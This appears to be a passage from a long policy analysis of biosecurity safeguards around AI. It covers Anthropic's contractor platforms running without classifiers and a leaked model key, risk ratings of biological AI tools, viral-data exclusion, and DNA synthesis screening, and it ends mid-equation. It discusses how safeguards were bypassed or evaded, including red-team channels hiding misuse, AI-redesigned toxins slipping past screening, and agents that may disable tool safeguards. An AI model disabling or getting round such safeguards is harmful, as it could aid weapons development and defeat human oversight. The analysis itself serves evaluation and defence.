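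To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people on these platforms typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

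The result is reassuring about the 62 and less so about the red-teaming. According to The Next Web, Anthropic itself identified a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to get in, and dangerous questions would look normal there. By subtraction, there were 378 such transcripts, so staff read about 8% of them. If one of the 378 came from someone with bad intentions, the chance that a random 30 would miss it is

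348 ÷ 378 ≈ 0.92

and even if there were ten, the sample would miss all of them about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size.

Anthropic also argued that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its view that a novice would need sustained help over weeks or months. But the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, and someone could spread a long project over many short conversations. The better reason to think little harm resulted is that very few people want to make biological weapons, and an attacker would have had to know that the contractors' platforms lacked classifiers.

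A second fault affected some of the same contractors. In April 2026, after a tip from outside the company, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that biological misuse was unlikely. He thought it much more plausible that someone wanted to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

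### Whether a reviewer could have found the gap

Anthropic wrote in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A careful reader might have suspected such an omission from the public text alone, and could have asked whether there were ways to reach the models that the report didn't cover. The report explains that Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's and Google's cloud services and its own, and confirmed that each blocked the same content, but it does not mention contractors.

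Getting the right answer would have been harder. Anthropic did not know about the gap in February, so even an unredacted report would not have revealed it. Anthropic's logs could not have helped either, because the setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled logging. A reviewer who relied on documents and follow-up questions would have needed someone at Anthropic to check.

A practical test would have been much more likely to reveal that the classifiers ran on none of the contractors' traffic. The reviewer would have needed a complete list of the routes to Anthropic's models, including those for vendors, and permission to send a few prompts through each. A single prompt that the classifiers should have blocked, sent through a contractor's access, would have been enough. Such a test is closer to an audit than to a review of an argument, and it requires the kind of access that Anthropic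 did not promise outside evaluators until September 2026.

The August report gives two examples of outsiders finding flaws in systems they could probe. A METR staff member examined Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those the company already knew about. On biology, Mowshowitz concluded from the report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including its paid programme. The tip that exposed the stolen key also came from outside, which suggests that companies should make it easy for contractors to report problems too.

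Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code, to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The assessment, produced in 24 minutes, was mostly favourable, but it described one section, on a subject other than biology, as too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. No outside reviewer had comparable access, but a company's own model cannot provide an independent check on that company.

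### The revised rating

After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It still considers biological risk low. The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. This admission matters more because it applies to safeguards that nobody has yet found to be faulty.

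Neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so it is hard to judge how large the correction was. For novel weapons, however, the August report gives numbers. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that any one capable group attempts to create such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases the result. Multiplying the low figures and the high figures gives

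0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

Mowshowitz reports that the document's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are exactly ten times the products above, which would make sense if Anthropic assumed about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz thinks these estimates are too low. He notes that Anthropic accepts that secret weapons programmes probably exist, that the chance of success should rise as AI improves, and that accidental releases have happened before. Anthropic could answer that few weapons programmes aim for something far worse than COVID-19. But the estimates are multiplied together, so the result is sensitive to each of them. If the chance of an attempt were 50% for each group, the upper figure would rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10.

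COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, according to one estimate cited in the February report. Anthropic's upper figure, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, is about 0.2% a year, which for an event ten times as costly amounts to an expected loss of roughly $320 billion a year. A company can call such a risk low because it is improbable, but it would still justify a great deal of spending on prevention.

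Anthropic disclosed the lapse and the revised rating voluntarily, and Mowshowitz praised it for reporting embarrassing failures. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. The others may have fewer faults, or they may only have told the public less. Outside scrutiny of these reports remains optional. The policy that introduced them commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body created by Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so for the August report.

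### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Between the two reports, Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel weapons, now called CB-2. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, create and use a novel weapon with catastrophic potential. By August, the model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

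The change in wording affects the result, because a research assistant can save a team months of work, and so help it significantly, without replacing its chief scientist. Anthropic wrote in August that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, the same finding could well have meant that the models had crossed the threshold.

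There are reasonable arguments for the new version. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, and a threshold that almost any capable model crosses would not help a company decide when to do more. Scarce expertise is also a plausible bottleneck for a novel weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that a model substituting for experts is a sensible main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a model could make an existing team of specialists much faster without replacing any of them.

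He also objects to the timing. A threshold is meant to commit a company in advance to act when a model reaches it, and the commitment means little if the company can redefine the threshold as its models approach it. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even if they now think it too strict, unless they have strong evidence for changing it.

Anthropic's safeguards still became stricter in practice during this period, most visibly with the near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic restricted many dual-use research questions in its newer models because it could no longer give the same assurance about those models as about older ones. The change of wording therefore did not weaken public protection, at least at first, but it left more of the decision to the company's judgement. In the same story, John Thickstun,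 a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that AI companies were making value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight.

### Judging Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

In September 2026 a group of outside reviewers assessed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. They had no confidential material and worked mainly from the system card. They agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but criticised how Anthropic had reached its decision.

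The reviewers' main concern was that so much depended on a few people. Anthropic's case relied mostly on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement and original ideas and did not give reliable technical advice. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have been involved in some of this work, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. A small panel can easily miss a problem. If one in five qualified specialists would get dangerous help from a model, a panel of three would include none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), compared with about 13% of the time for a panel of nine.

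Automated tests could support the experts' judgements, but Anthropic had apparently added none for CB-2 since May. The reviewers also suspected that one existing test, on designing biological sequences, understated the model's ability. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (small units of text). The reviewers estimated that those tokens would cost about $50 and a specialist's time between $300 and $750. They estimated more cautiously that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

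The objection holds even if equal spending is not the right standard. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which would spend more than $50 if doing so produced a better design. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish how the model's score changed as its token allowance increased. If the score levelled off well before a million tokens, their concern would disappear.

They were most critical of the lack of outside testing. Anthropic had given other organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for risks such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. They proposed that, at a minimum, an independent assessor should see all the non-public data behind such a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review of the February report as the example to follow.

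This proposal would address some of their criticisms better than others. An assessor with the confidential data could count the experts, read their comments and see whether any dissented. But reading that data would not enlarge the panel or reveal what the model could have done with more computing power. Solving those problems would require new tests, run by Anthropic or by an outsider with access to the model.

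### Mythos 5.2 and sudden improvements

Mowshowitz, who agreed with Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. The existing evidence gives his doubt some support, because Anthropic's conclusions depend heavily on weaknesses experts have noticed in current models, such as poor strategic judgement. Nobody knows how quickly a new model might overcome them.

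Anthropic's models have already improved abruptly at least once. The February report covered Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. By April, contractors had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz describes the gap between the two models as equivalent to several release cycles. A review that takes months, as SecureBio's and METR's did, can easily assess a model that the company has since surpassed.

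Some models may never reach the stage at which outsiders usually test them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not intend to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The Next Web adds that the model had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Keeping it internal prevents the public from misusing it, but someone could still steal it. Anthropic does not claim that its security would stop a state, and states are among the actors most capable of using such a model to develop a novel weapon.

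## Rating AI tools that design proteins and genomes

Unlike Anthropic, most developers of biological AI tools publish no risk reports, set no thresholds and employ nobody to test their models. Many are university groups that release their code alongside a paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. There are more than a thousand biological AI tools, so outsiders first have to work out which ones deserve close examination.

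### How these tools differ from chatbots

A chatbot receives requests in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to recognise and refuse dangerous ones. A biological AI tool usually takes in a sequence or structure and returns a sequence, structure or score, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same input. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) argues that safety frameworks designed around refusals and content filters do not suit these tools. Many of them also need only modest computing power and public data, so controls on advanced chips have little effect on who can build them.

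These tools are also harder to test than chatbots. Experts can compare a chatbot's answer with what they already know, but to find out whether a tool can design a more dangerous virus, someone would have to make the virus and measure how dangerous it was. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* rejects this as too dangerous and too costly, and proposes that governments instead regularly survey the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities.

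In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and elsewhere recommend assessing what a model can do instead of checking it against a list of known pathogens. One such capability is predicting how a change would affect a pathogen's ability to spread. A list is easier to apply but misses new threats. They would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, to avoid burdening the great majority of biological research. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the dangerous capabilities the paper gives as examples, and nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

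### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, a survey of the kind GovAI describes. The team defined eight categories, ranging from protein engineering and genome design to vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and searched for tools in each. Zakaria gives the total as 1,131 tools, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives 1,107. Both give the number of countries as 76.

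From these, the team selected 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated each on two main dimensions: its misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning what it could contribute to harm, and its maturity and availability, meaning how well developed it was and how easily someone could obtain it. The team also mapped which steps from idea to weapon each tool might help with. A composite score determined each tool's colour.

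| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the index advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The 57 tools were leading ones, not a random sample, so the results do not show that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous.

Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats this figure, but it is less informative than it seems because availability counts towards the rating. An open tool is more likely to be red than an equally capable restricted one, so open tools should be common among red tools even if their developers were no more careless than others.

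Chan and colleagues found no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility, which is a better guide to developers' behaviour. If developers usually restricted their more dangerous tools, the most capable ones would be harder to get. But with only 57 tools, the team had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was stronger than about 0.36. Developers may therefore be slightly more careful with dangerous tools, but evidently most do not treat danger as a reason to limit access.

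The public index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution, since a list of the most dangerous tools would be an infohazard. Without the names, other scientists cannot challenge a rating or see whether a tool's developer has responded to it.

Manlangit and colleagues tried to assemble a substitute list for protein engineering, the category with the most need for immediate action according to the index, from Epoch AI's database of 361 models. Their list omitted the influential model ESM-2, which was listed in the database as a general-purpose tool, and ProteinMPNN, another widely used tool, which was not in the database. RAND's team searched more broadly, but any such survey can miss important tools.

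### An invented tool

To see how the parts of a rating fit together, suppose a university group builds VectorFit, a model that predicts which changes to a harmless virus would make it better at carrying genes into human cells. Doctors could use the model to improve gene therapy, but some of its predictions might also apply to harmful viruses.

Suppose also that assessors score capability, maturity and availability from 1 to 4 and combine them as follows:

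score = capability × (maturity + availability) ÷ 2

A score of 9 or more is red, and a score from 5 up to 9 is amber. The scales, formula and cut-offs here are invented for illustration, not taken from the index. Multiplying the scores for dangerous capability and availability makes sense because a low score on either makes the other matter less.

| Case | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Score | Colour |
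|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorFit, free to download | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10.5 | Red |
| VectorFit, for verified users only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | Amber |
| VectorFit, free, with a more sceptical assessor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Amber |
| A mature, free tool with little misuse potential | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither |

VectorFit's developers could move its rating from red to amber without changing the model, by limiting who can use it. But the rating would change by the same amount if one assessor thought the published evidence of the model's abilities was weaker than another did. Two experts could easily differ by one point after reading the same paper, particularly if the paper reported tests only on harmless viruses.

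### A continuous version

A one-off index goes out of date quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Zakaria notes that most of the 57 leading tools had appeared within 18 months of the research.

RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory as a permanent successor. Software would eventually search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model would process their technical descriptions and suggest which ones experts should review first. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and give trusted government users more detailed assessments. Officials could then act on a named tool without publicising it, but independent scientists still could not check most of the ratings.

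RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter their model's characteristics and release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

Developers could consult the calculator before release, which could make it more useful than the index in that respect. VectorFit's developers could compare an open release with a restricted one. A small university group without a biosecurity specialist might learn that its work raises a concern. But the calculator would depend on honest and well-informed answers, and a group that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities may not know what to enter.

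### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Because users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, some developers of open biological models have left risky data out of training to try to prevent dangerous abilities from forming. SecureBio's topic lists serve the same purpose for language models. The developers of Evo and Evo 2, which learn from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The team behind the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

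As expected, the Evo models performed poorly when asked to predict how mutations affect the excluded viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests to find out whether this poor performance would last if someone modified the model. Researchers from Scale AI, Princeton University, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the tests, which measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease.

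They found that exclusion was not a reliable safeguard on its own. Further training restored some of Evo 2's missing ability, sometimes quickly, but this worked much less well for viruses that differed more from those in the new data. The researchers also found signs that the original model already contained some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

Evo 2's performance was still weak after these changes. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post by Wei, Siegel and Henderson about the study, puts the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations at only around 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that correlation shows that the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation, which Wei, Siegel and Henderson consider far too low for reliable misuse. Evo 2 had roughly caught up with a protein model trained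 on viral data, but that model was not good at the task either.

The evidence that Evo 2 had kept hidden knowledge also has limits. Wei and colleagues ran the same analysis on a general language model that had not been trained on DNA. That model reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score for the effects of mutations and more than half for severity of disease. Evo 2's lead suggests it had learned something relevant, but much of its score did not depend on training on genomes.

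Wei and colleagues could not compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses, because none existed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made this kind of comparison possible by training protein models with and without viral data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, SecureBio and the University of Oxford.

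Exclusion worked better than the earlier study might suggest, as long as nobody modified the model. Between the smallest and the largest size, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the models trained on everything and by 0.071 in those trained without viruses. The models without viral data therefore got only

0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. For other proteins they got 99% of it, so excluding viruses cost ordinary biology almost nothing. The average hides large differences, however. In the largest model, only one family of viruses showed a clear decline in this test.

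Maiwald and colleagues then confirmed that training a model on the excluded data restores the lost performance. The cost was modest, although it rose with the size of the model. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, both studies support the conclusion that excluding data limits what a casual user can do with an open model but protects much less against someone with the skills to retrain it.

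More encouragingly for biosecurity, the models mostly needed data from a family of viruses to do well on that family, and data from other families was a poor substitute. Controlling access to the most sensitive data could therefore strengthen exclusion. This would help mainly with data that scientists have yet to produce, since most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues followed a similar policy by withholding their models, the excluded data and the retraining code.

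### NTI's forum and tiered access

If a safeguard inside an open model does not last, the main alternative is to control who can obtain the model. NTI has done the most to develop this idea for biological tools. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* distinguishes built-in guardrails, such as data exclusion, from managed access, which covers the range of options between fully open and fully closed software. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* summarises a later framework with three parts: assign each tool a risk level, match that level to a tier of access, and verify that users are legitimate.

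Developers could keep low-risk tools free to download, offer riskier ones through a website where people submit jobs without receiving the model, and reserve the most dangerous for approved institutions. The Global Risk Index could help sort tools into these tiers.

NTI also set up the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes as a platform for policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity experts. Such forums matter more for biological tools than for chatbots, because a few companies make the leading chatbots, while the 57 tools in the index came from 24 countries. The forum produced NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The names on it include an Anthropic employee, an executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, and leading figures from IBBIS, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Several of them also write the tests and ratings that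 tiered access would depend on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the length of the list might suggest.

NTI also publishes regular reviews of the field. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), based on interviews with experts up to the start of April, found steady, incremental progress. RFdiffusion3, a new open-source protein-design tool, was about ten times faster than its predecessor. Large biological models still performed poorly on data unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

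Teran also found that some of the most capable tools were becoming private for commercial reasons. Companies such as Isomorphic Labs and Nabla do not give outsiders access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes the models' abilities harder to see, and an index that relies on published work could miss these models.

Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Global Risk Index, for example, recommends action on 13 tools, but there is no agreed standard for whether a red rating should lead to a warning, restricted access or withdrawal.

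### What a published paper can show

A rating drawn from scientific papers measures what a tool might contribute to harm, not whether anyone has misused it or could do so successfully. Authors tend to report tests on which their model did well, and the weaknesses Teran describes suggest that many tools would do worse on an unfamiliar virus. An attacker would also have to make and test whatever the tool designed. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed that it worked.

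Peppin and colleagues had already extended their doubts about the chatbot studies to biological tools. The index does not refute those doubts, because it was not designed to measure how likely an attack is. It is easier to defend as a way to decide which tools to examine first, and a rating based on papers is adequate for that if closer testing follows.

Restricting a tool directly on the basis of its rating is harder to justify, because the score does not include the drawbacks of restriction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to help develop vaccines and treatments. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND's defence strategy would protect the same tools and datasets that are contributing to some of the most exciting medical advances. Other laboratories need access to a model to check its results or adapt it to a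 neglected disease. Tiered access would preserve some of this work, but a university group would have to pay for servers and find someone to vet applicants, and scientists at little-known institutions could wait longest for approval.

Supporters of restriction can reply that it would affect few tools. Half of the leading tools in the index needed no immediate action, and Pannu and colleagues want controls only where a capability could contribute to a pandemic. This is a good answer to the charge that tiered access would end open science, but a weaker one to doubts that restriction would work, because AI agents can now help people get around restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, rebuilt published biological tools from the papers that described them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may also ignore or disable safeguards in individual tools. It suggests that companies restrict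 and log their agents' riskier uses of such tools and add human review.

### What developers have changed

Some developers of biological tools have taken precautions, but the timing or motive makes it hard to credit outside ratings for them. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build such models, signed voluntary commitments to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. The Evo and ESM3 teams had also excluded viral data before the index appeared. Google DeepMind limits access to its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, which protects a commercially valuable product as well as the public.

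Two later changes are closer to what NTI proposes. In September 2025, the month the index came out, the vaccine funder CEPI announced a collaboration with Sentinel Bio to build biosecurity into its AI system for vaccine development, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2025). CEPI did not present this as a response to the index. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to approved partners. It connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, so OpenAI's vetting also controls who can use it to operate them. But OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme and could adopt tiered access far more easily than a university laboratory could.

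The index has had a clearer influence on how AI companies describe the problem. The Frontier Model Forum cites it repeatedly in its July 2026 paper on agents and biological tools, and advises developers to consider how mature a tool is when they assess risk. This does not show whether anyone has restricted a red-rated tool, and outsiders cannot find out while the names are secret. Without naming the tools, RAND could report how many of the 13 have had their terms of access changed since the rating.

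## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A sequence designed with an AI tool is only text until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse a dangerous order regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used. Several nonprofits therefore focus on this step instead of on the models. In Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), staff of the funder Sentinel Bio report that they and their research partners examined more than 200 other points where controls might interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. A supplier can see from a DNA order who the customer is and what they want to make, but can learn almost nothing about the purpose of an order for pipettes.

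### From order to shipment

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with a large database. If the best match is a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. The company separately checks the customer's background, such as their employer, publications and any sanctions against them. Staff follow up doubtful cases, and the company then fills, delays or refuses the order.

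*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the software check as a limited rule-out test. The check detects known hazards and their close variants but can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them. It also flags some harmless genes because they come from a regulated organism. DNA makers therefore face the same two kinds of error that BioTIER measures in chatbots.

Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. The Institute for Progress essay cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check at most 2%. Companies that skip the checks can still undercut their competitors. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026),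 which summarises a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, calls this a collective action problem.

### IBBIS and SecureDNA

IBBIS and SecureDNA both offer free screening software, but DNA makers use the two systems differently. Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)* describes IBBIS as a Swiss foundation launched in February 2024. IBBIS publishes the code of its tool, the Common Mechanism. A company can run the tool on its own computers and see why an order was flagged. IBBIS is also working with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and other partners to draft a minimum standard for what companies should collect and verify about their customers.

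SecureDNA screens orders through an online service. The DNA maker encrypts each order before sending it, so SecureDNA cannot read it, and the DNA maker cannot read SecureDNA's database of hazards. According to the Institute for Progress essay, SecureDNA can also check very short pieces of DNA with few false alarms.

Open code is easier for outsiders to examine and improve, but people with bad intentions can study it too. A hidden database reveals less, but its users have to trust a list they cannot inspect. Checking customers accounts for most of the cost of screening, and neither tool makes it much cheaper.

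### Proteins redesigned with AI

Two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences differ considerably, so software that looks for similar sequences might miss a toxin that someone had redesigned with AI. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from Microsoft, IBBIS, two DNA makers and several groups that build screening software.

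Working entirely on computers, the team used openly available design software to generate thousands of variants of proteins of concern, then checked whether the screening tools recognised them. The tools did not detect the variants reliably, and their developers released updates. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a later review, reports that the updated tools flagged 97% of the variants.

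Wittmann and colleagues say the improvement applies to variants "more likely to retain wild type–like function", meaning those that should still work like the natural protein. Prioritizing these variants is sensible because a toxin that no longer works is harmless, but it relies on predicting which variants would work. The Institute for Progress essay mentions laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. The study is therefore strong evidence that the software had a weakness, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could have exploited it. Someone who tried several variants against the updated tools would also very probably set off an alert, though the alert helps only if the company acts on it.

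This is a clearer case of a test improving a safeguard than SecureBio's assessments of OpenAI's models, because the team measured detection before and after the change. But the test was less independent, since some of the people responsible for the software were co-authors. Their involvement probably sped up the repairs.

A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the updated tools on redesigned sequences divided into short pieces. Two detected the pieces reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper still urges developers to find other approaches. Some developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles.

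*Science* rejected the original manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, was not surprised, because the team wanted to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The solution was to have IBBIS control the sensitive data and methods and decide how much each applicant may see. Horvitz arranged an endowment to pay for this. The paper was the first that *Science* published with tiered access.

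The arrangement lets other scientists check the findings, which the Global Risk Index does not allow for its unnamed tools. But IBBIS employed Alexanian, the paper's second author, at the time. A scientist who wants to challenge the study therefore needs permission from an organisation with a stake in it. A panel with no connection to the paper could hear appeals from people IBBIS turns down.

### The joint letter of June 2026

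AI companies soon publicly supported mandatory screening. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a joint letter on DNA screening was published late in the evening of 3 June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. The full text is in the foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

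The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, along with the heads of SecureBio, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, or the machines that make them, to check sequences, check customers and keep records of orders. Records matter because some orders look harmless individually, and investigators may recognise the danger only by looking at them together. The signatories also invited states to act, using existing federal and industry guidelines.

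The letter's main evidence about AI is the kind of result that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test produced, in which models outperformed virologists in their own fields. Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, also cited it when explaining why she had signed. A nonprofit's benchmark became part of the public case for regulating DNA makers. But the signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside the companies' chief executives.

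Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene makers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place to test biosecurity tools at NIST, the US standards agency (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the goal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November.

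### The American rules of November 2026

The White House acted first, though 15 months after its own deadline. On 5 November it issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
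- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

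The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened orders. NIST will now write the standards and test the screening software and suppliers' checks by trying to get past them. DNA makers that want federally funded customers will therefore have to let an outsider test them, while SecureBio still needs an AI company's consent to test its model.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises biosecurity experts' reactions collected by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for all it has to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its unclear wording and weak coverage of short sequences. He has an interest in how short sequences are covered because he previously held a post at the SecureDNA Foundation.

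Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many benchtop machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier in the American market. A law would also prevent a future president from revising the rules without Congress, as one could with the present policy.

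### How much screening is enough

The Institute for Progress essay proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It bases the first target on a model of an attacker who can be deterred, refused or caught, and may try again. A much simpler version of this model shows why both coverage and follow-up matter.

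Suppose that a share *c* of companies screen, and that those companies recognise a dangerous order with probability *e*. An attacker who picks a company at random is then refused with probability *s* = *c* × *e*. Suppose also that each refusal ends the attempt with probability *r*, because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance *P* of eventually getting the DNA satisfies

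*P* = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)*P*

which gives

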